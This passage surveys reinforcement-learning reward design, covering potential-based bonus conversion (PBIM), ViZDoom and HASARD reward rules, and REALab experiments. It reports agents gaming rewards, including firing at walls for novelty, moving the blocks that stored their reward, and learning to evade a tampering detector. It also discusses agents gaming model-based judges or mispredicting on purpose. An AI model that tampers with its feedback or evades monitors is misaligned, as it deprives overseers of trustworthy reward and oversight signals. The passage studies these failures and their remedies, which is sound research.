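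Without this property, an agent can gain reward by moving in loops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the same work, describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned reward for moving towards a goal. Moving away carried no penalty, so the cyclist rode in small circles and never arrived. With a potential that rose towards the goal, it would have lost reward on the outward half of each circle.

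Yuan gives an example on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent loses 1 point per step. The potential is minus the number of squares between the agent and the goal, and training with it was much faster. But this potential reveals the goal's location to the agent, and a designer who knew that location would hardly need a novelty bonus. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which Ng and colleagues suggested using when it is known, but knowing it amounts to having already solved the task.

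Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form. ICM's bonus is never negative, so an agent going around a loop collects a bonus on every lap that produces any prediction error, and no later step cancels it. A potential in the original theorem also depends only on the state, whereas a room's novelty depends on what the agent has seen before. Yuan therefore warns that such bonuses may change the best policy, but adds that they often lead to better policies in experiments.

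### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert almost any bonus into a potential-based one. The agent earns its bonus normally on every step except the last. On the last step, it pays back everything it has earned, with interest to undo the discounting. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the final payment is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

where F₀ is the bonus on the first step. If an agent earns 0.5 on each of three steps and the discount factor is 0.99, it pays back about 1.53 on the fourth. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonus then totals exactly zero, whatever the agent did.

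According to the theorem, this conversion, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), leaves the set of best policies unchanged as long as the bonus at each step doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. ICM and RND meet this condition because they compute the bonus from what has already happened. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for influence over what happens next, generally doesn't.

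The proof concerns an agent partway through an episode. The final deduction will cancel any bonus the agent earns from now on. It also includes the bonuses from earlier steps, but no present action can change those, so they don't affect which action is best. Episodes can vary in length, and ordinary potential-based shaping needs a correction when they do. Without it, an agent that can choose where an episode ends could gain extra reward by finishing in a state with a high potential.

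An exploration bonus is usually positive, so under plain PBIM the agent receives small gains throughout the episode and one large loss at the end. It may learn that the places where episodes tend to end are bad, and in an exploration task those are often the places it needs to reach. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each step, so the bonus at each step and the final adjustment both average close to zero.

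### What happened in the tests

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach the far corner within 640 steps. They trained PPO with a recurrent network and the visit bonus described above, at three settings chosen to make the bonus change the best policy rarely, sometimes and often. The table shows the average episode length after training, with the number of training steps needed in brackets.

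| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 35.9 (2.95 million) | did not learn | did not learn |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29 million) | did not learn | did not learn |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.8 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

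At the highest weight, the agent with the ordinary bonus took about 11 more steps per episode than the one with normalised PBIM. Some of those extra steps were presumably the stalling that the inequality predicts. Normalised PBIM also learned almost five times as fast at that weight, but slightly slower at the lowest weight, where the ordinary bonus did little harm.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's significance tests make it look. Forbes and colleagues seem to have trained one agent per setting, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel, so the tests compare episodes rather than separate training runs. Two methods succeeded at one setting and failed at the others, which suggests that luck could matter a good deal.

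The second test was a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Agents lost 100 points for falling off, gained 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for every other move. The researchers added an RND bonus and deliberately made it unsuitable for such a simple task by tuning it to stay large. Over ten runs, agents with the ordinary bonus or plain PBIM didn't learn to reach the goal. Agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those without a bonus. This is good evidence that the conversion can neutralise a harmful bonus, though the bonus gave no advantage in this grid.

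### A guarantee about the best policy

The theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that agents will learn that policy. On a longer cliff, with 50 squares from start to goal, no agent settled on a stable route within 10,000 episodes, and on average they all ended up falling off. The agents with normalised PBIM had found the goal and scored significantly better than those without a bonus, but the value of reaching it had not yet spread back to the squares near the start.

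PBIM's bonus adds nothing to the total reward over a full episode because a final adjustment cancels it, so an agent that had fully learned its reward would ignore the bonus. The bonus can guide exploration only until the agent learns about that adjustment. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the long delay before the adjustment as an advantage. They suggest that in the easiest DoorKey setting the agent learned to ignore the bonus too early, which slowed its training.

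In a DeepMind Lab maze, PBIM would remove the threshold calculated above, since no bonus weight could make firing the best policy. But the agent would still earn a bonus with each shot and lose it up to 1,800 decisions later, so it might fire for a long time before learning to stop. In the experiments without a task reward, every policy would earn a total of zero, so firing would be as good as exploring and the theorem would not rule it out.

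Discounting creates a further obstacle because the later deduction that cancels a bonus must be larger than the bonus itself. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on the first of 1,800 decisions requires a deduction of about 36 million on the last. No network could easily learn values on that scale alongside a goal reward of 10. In DoorKey, the deduction could be at most about 600 times the bonus, and it was far smaller in successful episodes because they were short.

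In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues place PBIM within a wider family of conversions called Generalized Reward Matching. They prove that this family includes every potential-based shaping function, and report that some members did better than PBIM in their test environments.

*BAMDP Shaping*, by Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, extends potential-based shaping by treating what the agent knows as part of the state, so a potential can depend on knowledge as well as position. An agent would then earn reward for moving to a state of greater knowledge. If the potential is 10, the discount factor is 0.99 and a shot teaches the agent nothing, the shot earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, however surprising it looks. Schmidhuber's reward for improved predictions comes close to this form if the error is measured over everything the agent might encounter, not just at the current step. It is hard to find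 a measure of knowledge that rises only when the agent learns something useful for the task, because learning exactly how light spreads over wallpaper also adds to its knowledge.

### Fading the bonus out

A simpler remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight to zero during training. Only the task reward then remains, so the best policy is the original one. PIES, a method Forbes and colleagues discuss, does this for shaping rewards in general. They object that it protects the best policy only by removing the extra reward for part of the training, so the designer has to balance the help against the harm. Another method they describe automatically raises the weight where exploration helps and lowers it where it doesn't, but without a guarantee.

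The right schedule depends on the task. Suppose the weight starts at 0.55 and halves every 2 million decisions. With the invented bonus used above, the weight falls below the threshold after about 4.5 million decisions if there is a goal every 100 steps, and after about 14.5 million if there is one every 400. Savinov and colleagues allowed 20 million decisions in total.

If the agent has found the goal by the time the bonus is gone, the task reward can take over. If it has spent the whole time firing at walls, it is left with a sparse reward and a policy trained to fire. Cho and Tran (2026) prove in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* that the learning signal from a sparse task reward shrinks at least in proportion to the agent's chance of meeting a reward. An agent that is unlikely to reach the goal therefore gets almost no signal to correct the firing.

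### Keeping the explorer separate

The bonus can do less damage if one policy earns it and another does the task. *Never Give Up*, the 2020 method with an episodic and a lifelong bonus, trains a range of policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, including one with a weight of zero. All of them can learn from the experience that the others collect, so the zero-weight policy can learn a route to a goal that a policy with a higher weight found, while earning no bonus itself for firing at walls.

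The separation doesn't fix poor exploration. If every policy with a positive weight spent its time shooting at a wall, the zero-weight policy would have mostly that behavior to learn from. Using a range of weights gives some protection, since firing may be attractive at high weights but not at low ones.

Cho and Tran's method, Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO), separates the rewards differently, by making several copies of a base policy and giving each copy its own intrinsic reward.

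1. Each copy trains on its intrinsic reward alone for a few updates, five in the main experiments.
2. The algorithm measures how much task reward each copy now earns, and how a change to the copy would increase it.
3. It traces that change back through the copy's updates to work out how the base policy should have started.
4. It adjusts the base policy accordingly, giving the most weight to the copies that earned the most task reward.

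If one copy earns 1, another earns 0, and the temperature, which controls the weighting, is 0.1, the first gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight. A copy that had learned to fire at walls would therefore have little influence once another had found the goal. If no copy had found the goal, there would be no task reward to trace back, and the base policy would have nothing to learn from.

IRPO doesn't fully separate the explorer from the worker. Its final policy is the copy of the base policy that earns the highest task reward, and that copy's last few updates came from an intrinsic reward. The base policy is trained to be a starting point from which those updates lead to a good result. IRPO can therefore find the best policy only if a few such updates can reach it from some starting point, and Cho and Tran acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

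Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine sparse-reward tasks, including grid mazes, a simulated ant in a maze and a robot arm, with ten runs each. It had the best final performance in seven and roughly tied with other methods in two. A variant of RND that adds its bonus to the task reward in the usual way barely improved on plain PPO in the grid mazes and failed completely with the robot arm. Cho and Tran attribute this to mixing the rewards, which they say makes it hard for the agent to tell which actions led to success. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because IRPO also used a different intrinsic reward, which pushes the agent to spread out across the map.

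With meaningless intrinsic rewards from a random network, IRPO did worse in a grid maze but about as well in one of the continuous mazes, with more variation between runs. This is encouraging because a surprise bonus that rewards shots is also a poor guide to the goal. However, these mazes are an easier problem than DeepMind Lab, since the agents received between 4 and 27 numbers describing their state instead of a first-person image, and none of the intrinsic rewards could be triggered endlessly by pressing a button.

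## Do first-person agents also game rewards that have nothing to do with novelty?

First-person agents also game rewards that have nothing to do with novelty. In one simulated 3D world, an agent could either collect apples or disturb the blocks that recorded its reward, and it disturbed the blocks in 78 percent of episodes. Agents in ViZDoom have also scored well by ignoring harm that the reward didn't count, and have responded to a penalty by doing almost nothing. Newer agents learn first from human play or language models, so they depend less on novelty bonuses, but some are judged by a second model, which they could also game.

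### What ViZDoom's own rewards pay for

The standard ViZDoom maps have simple scoring rules. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for ten of them, including these four.

| Map | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Basic | +106 for killing the target, −5 per shot, −1 per tick |
| Defend the Center | +1 per kill, −1 for dying |
| Deadly Corridor | forward position along the corridor, +1,000 for the armor at the end, −100 for dying |
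| Health Gathering | +1 per tick alive, −100 for dying |

In Basic, hitting the target earns 106 points, each shot loses 5 and each tick loses 1. An agent that kills the target with one shot after 10 ticks therefore scores 91, while an agent that never fires loses 300 points in the 300 ticks allowed. The tick penalty discourages waiting and the shot penalty discourages wild firing, but a shot is still worth taking if it has more than about a 5 percent chance of hitting. Firing at a bare wall only loses points. The DeepMind Lab mazes had no penalty for shooting, and the ICM agent that fired at walls there lost only time.

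Wydmuch and colleagues note that designers can set a reward for "living" or "dying" without writing a script. The living reward is negative in the Basic map, where delay is a failure, and positive in Health Gathering, where survival is the whole task. Health Gathering gives no reward for picking up a medical kit, so an agent gains from kits only if they keep it alive.

Deadly Corridor's reward is easier to get wrong. The reward for moving forward is a form of reward shaping, and it prevents agents from gaining reward by pacing back and forth only if moving back subtracts as much as moving forward adds. If the game rewarded the position itself on every tick, an agent could accumulate reward by standing still near the far end. The game also gives no reward for killing the monsters along the way, and the penalty for dying only cancels the reward for 100 units of progress, so running into gunfire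 yields a net gain whenever it advances the agent by more than 100 units. These are weaknesses in the rules, not observed cases of agents exploiting them.

### HASARD: ignoring, penalizing and capping harm

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six ViZDoom tasks that measure task reward and the cost of harm separately. In Remedy Rush, for example, the agent earns 1, 3 or 6 points for health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. They gave each task three difficulty levels and trained every method for 500 million steps with five random seeds.

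Plain PPO ignored the cost. A variant called PPOCost subtracted it from the reward. Other methods capped it, which means solving

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ budget

One of these, PPOLag, trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ when the agent is over budget and lowers it when the agent is under. PPOPID adjusts the same trade-off with a controller that also responds to how long the agent has been over budget and whether the excess is growing. The table gives the results for Remedy Rush.

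| Treatment of cost | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored (PPO) | 50.8 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| Subtracted (PPOCost) | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Capped (PPOLag) | 36.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Capped (PPOPID) | 38.2 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 5.1 |

The PPO agent picked up more than 50 harmful items per episode, since nothing in its reward discouraged it. Subtracting a penalty for these items from the reward worked fairly well on level 1, but on level 3 it produced an agent that collected almost no items, good or bad.

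Level 3 starts with 10 small health items and 80 harmful ones, compared with 30 and 40 on level 1, and the lights go out periodically. An agent that wanders at random will mostly lose points, so it can easily learn to avoid everything. But if each harmful item cancels 1 point, PPOPID's behavior would score about 8.4 under the penalized reward, while doing nothing scores 0. Doing nothing would score higher only if each harmful item cancelled more than about 2.6 points. Unless the penalty was that heavy, the inactive agent had failed to find a better policy, and it would be wrong to call its inactivity an exploit.

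A penalty can also help the agent do the task. In Armament Burden, the agent delivers weapons to a base, and it is slowed down and penalized if it carries too much. In Tomilin and colleagues' level 2 results, PPOCost earned 7.6 and PPO only 4.2, which contradicts their statement that PPO sets the upper bound on reward in every environment. On level 3, where the map also has acid pits and worthless decoys, PPOCost again did almost nothing and earned 0.04.

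The caps had a different weakness, because they gave an agent no reason to go below them. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at enemies while neutral characters move about nearby, and the cost is the number of neutral characters it kills. PPO killed 41, 61 and 84 per episode on the three levels. PPOPID killed 5.0, 5.1 and 5.0, apparently reaching the cap each time, although the designers made sure that agents could always avoid costs. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with tighter caps on level 1, and it kept to them but earned a lower reward.

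Training on easier levels first reduced the excessive caution. PPOPID earned a reward of 6.7 on Remedy Rush after 300 million steps on level 3 alone. With 100 million steps on each level in turn, it earned 18.8 at a similar safety cost.

One HASARD reward has an opening that a cost budget wouldn't necessarily close. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down into a cave and earns

0.05 × max(0, previous height − present height)

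The formula rewards downward movement but doesn't penalize upward movement, so an agent that jumps on the spot earns reward each time it lands. Falls of up to 96 units do no damage. If a jump rises 50 units and takes a second, an agent could earn 150 points by jumping for the whole minute, compared with the 243 that PPO earned on level 1. On level 3, the pillars move up and down, so an agent might also earn reward by riding one. PPO scored 487 there, twice its level 1 score, which could be the result of riding pillars or of a deeper cave. Penalizing upward movement at the same rate would cancel the reward from jumping and riding.

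### REALab: a reward the agent can pick up

In all these tasks, the agent could affect its reward only by playing the game. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built *REALab*, a first-person world for studying reward tampering. The simulator stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in the room, with no protected reward channel, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads.

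The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the "offset" block corrupts only the next reading, because the simulator puts that block back in place for each new value. Moving the "base" block corrupts every later reading, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if any reading differed from the true value by more than 10, and scored the agents on the apples they actually collected.

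| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewards, protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards, through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

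The agent with ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. It observed returns roughly 300 times as large as normal. The 6 percent for the protected channel is a useful baseline because that agent had nothing to gain from the blocks and presumably just bumped into them.

The approval agents got a different kind of feedback, in which a simulated supervisor rated an action at each step by its long-term consequences. Each agent maximised only the next rating, so it had no reason to cross the room to reach a block. It mostly gathered apples, but it picked up blocks that it passed on the way.

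Decoupling also removes that incentive. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Suppose the supervisor rates gathering apples at 1 and grabbing a block at 0, and grabbing the block adds 100 to the next reading. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees 1 for apples and 100 for the block. If it instead draws the two actions independently, with apples and the block equally likely each time, grabbing the block raises the average reading for both by 50. The averages are then 51 for apples and 50 for the block, so gathering apples still gets the higher reading.

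Uesato and colleagues prove that this works on average for the policy-gradient version, which adjusts action probabilities directly, if tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. They admit this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action that raised only its own rating would violate it.

The method also relied on a supervisor network that had already been trained on the task with the true rewards, so it could play well before the agent began. The results are averages over only two seeds, although scores and tampering rates varied little between seeds for most methods. Most of the fall in tampering from 78 percent came with the switch to approval, which changed both the feedback and how far ahead the agent planned. Decoupling then cut tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points.

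The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted its estimated probability from the reward, and ended the episode when that probability passed 0.5. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent it hadn't trained on. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

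It is harder to judge whether agents trained by imitation tamper with their feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that received a demonstrator's actions through the blocks, copied them, and gathered apples without touching the blocks. Uesato and colleagues report tampering in 8 percent of episodes for two imitation methods, but they trained those agents with a protected channel. When feedback came through the blocks, imitation scored significantly worse, which they attribute mainly to how the blocks stored the actions.

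### Starting from human play

An agent that begins by copying people has less need of a novelty bonus, because it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. Ouyang and colleagues started with two vision-language models, which take in images and text, and trained them to copy the play in 6,044 recordings of people playing 172 games. They then trained the models with PPO in 16 synthetic games, where a program computed the reward from the state of the game. On a set of Minecraft tasks, the smaller model succeeded 52 percent of the time after copying and PPO, but only 17 percent after PPO alone.

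The resulting Player-1 models were tested on ten ViZDoom maps without any reinforcement learning there, with 50 trials per map. Each score is the game's own reward divided by a fixed number for that map.

| ViZDoom maps | Smaller model, human play only | Smaller model, after PPO | Larger model, human play only | Larger model, after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision shooting | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
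| Goal navigation | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Mobile combat | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Survival | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| All ten maps | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The best rival system scored 0.39 overall. PPO made both models better at shooting and survival, but the smaller one got worse at mobile combat and the larger one slightly worse at navigation. The goal navigation score combines My Way Home with Deadly Corridor, so it doesn't show how often the agents found the vest.

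During training, the models also lost up to 1 point a turn for long-winded reasoning and 1 point for an invalid action. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the models had only learned to avoid these penalties. The game scores rose along with the penalized rewards, which they take as confirmation of "genuine task completion". This shows that the models did more than avoid penalties, but they could still have exploited the game score, since that was what they were rewarded for. Their improvement in Minecraft and ViZDoom is better evidence against such an exploit, because a trick that works in only one synthetic game wouldn't be much use there. Before training, people had also tested the games and checked that the scores followed the intended rules.

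According to Ouyang and colleagues, SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's 2025 agent for virtual worlds, practices in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, with rewards based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. This allows practice in worlds where nobody has written a scoring program, but the agent can also earn rewards when the Gemini-based judge wrongly scores its behavior as success. REALab's tampering detector was a much smaller network with a narrower job, but it shows how a judge that looks reliable on one agent's behavior can fail once another agent trains against it. Ouyang and colleagues list SIMA 2 as not publicly available, which makes it hard for outsiders to test whether its judge fails in the same way.

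### Curiosity for agents that predict in words

Novelty bonuses haven't disappeared from this newer kind of agent. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, added one to a vision-language model that writes down what it expects to see before it acts. Their method, GLANCE, converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into image features, ŷ, and compares them with the features of the next image, y. The bonus is

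β × ‖ŷ/‖ŷ‖ − y/‖y‖‖²

where β is the weight. Like ICM's bonus, it is largest when the prediction is wrong.

The tasks included finding objects in indoor scenes from a first-person view. The bonus raised the success rate on this task from 81 to 87 percent with frequent task rewards and from 79 to 81 percent with sparser ones. With a third training method, the success rate fell from 81 to 79 percent. The benefit was clearer in Sokoban, a two-dimensional box-pushing puzzle, where success with sparser rewards rose from 61 to 74 percent.

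Li and colleagues varied the weight β and found that 0.5 "distracts the agent", while values between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best. They did not test the agent with a noisy television or any other source of endless surprise. The navigation task also gave the agent little opportunity to procrastinate, because an episode allowed at most 20 actions, all of which moved the agent or turned its camera.

When the bonus faded, Li and colleagues reset the small network that converts predictions into image features. The prediction error jumped, so the agent was again rewarded for looking at familiar things. Success rates rose after these resets. But the resets restore the bonus even when nothing in the environment is new, so they could also draw the agent back to an old distraction, which is another reason to test the method with noise.

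The design creates a further risk that ICM doesn't have. ICM's forward model is separate from the policy, but here the agent writes its own predictions and earns more when they are wrong, so it could raise its bonus by predicting badly on purpose. The version with frequent rewards discourages this by using a language model to check the predictions against the true state and reward accurate ones. The sparser version has no such check. Tracking the accuracy of the written predictions during training would show whether the agent had learned to make them worse on purpose.

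The language-model judge also has loopholes. In Sokoban, it is instructed to accept any prediction if the box ends up on the target, so a prediction can be wrong about everything else and still earn the reward. This only happens in a state the designers wanted the agent to reach.

### What was gamed, and what stopped it

The table compares cases in which agents in first-person worlds exploited their rewards during training.

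| What the agent exploited | What it did | What reduced the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A novelty bonus (ICM in DeepMind Lab) | Fired at walls | A bonus for distance from remembered views |
| A task reward that left out harm (PPO in HASARD) | Picked up harmful items, killed neutral characters | A cap on the cost, but only down to the cap |
| A feedback channel (REALab) | Moved the blocks that stored its reward | A protected channel, or decoupled approval |
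| A learned judge (REALab's tampering detector) | Moved both blocks in small steps | A protected channel; the detector alone failed |

The table omits shaped task rewards because the ways to game them in Deadly Corridor and Precipice Plunge are only possibilities. The most successful remedies made the unwanted action earn less reward in the first place. Subtracting a penalty was less reliable. It worked on HASARD's easier levels, but on some of the hardest ones the agent gave up on the task. In REALab, the agent learned to evade the detector.

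A designer may also be unable to use caps or decoupled approval, because a cap requires a way to measure the harm and decoupled approval requires a supervisor who can judge actions the agent hasn't taken.
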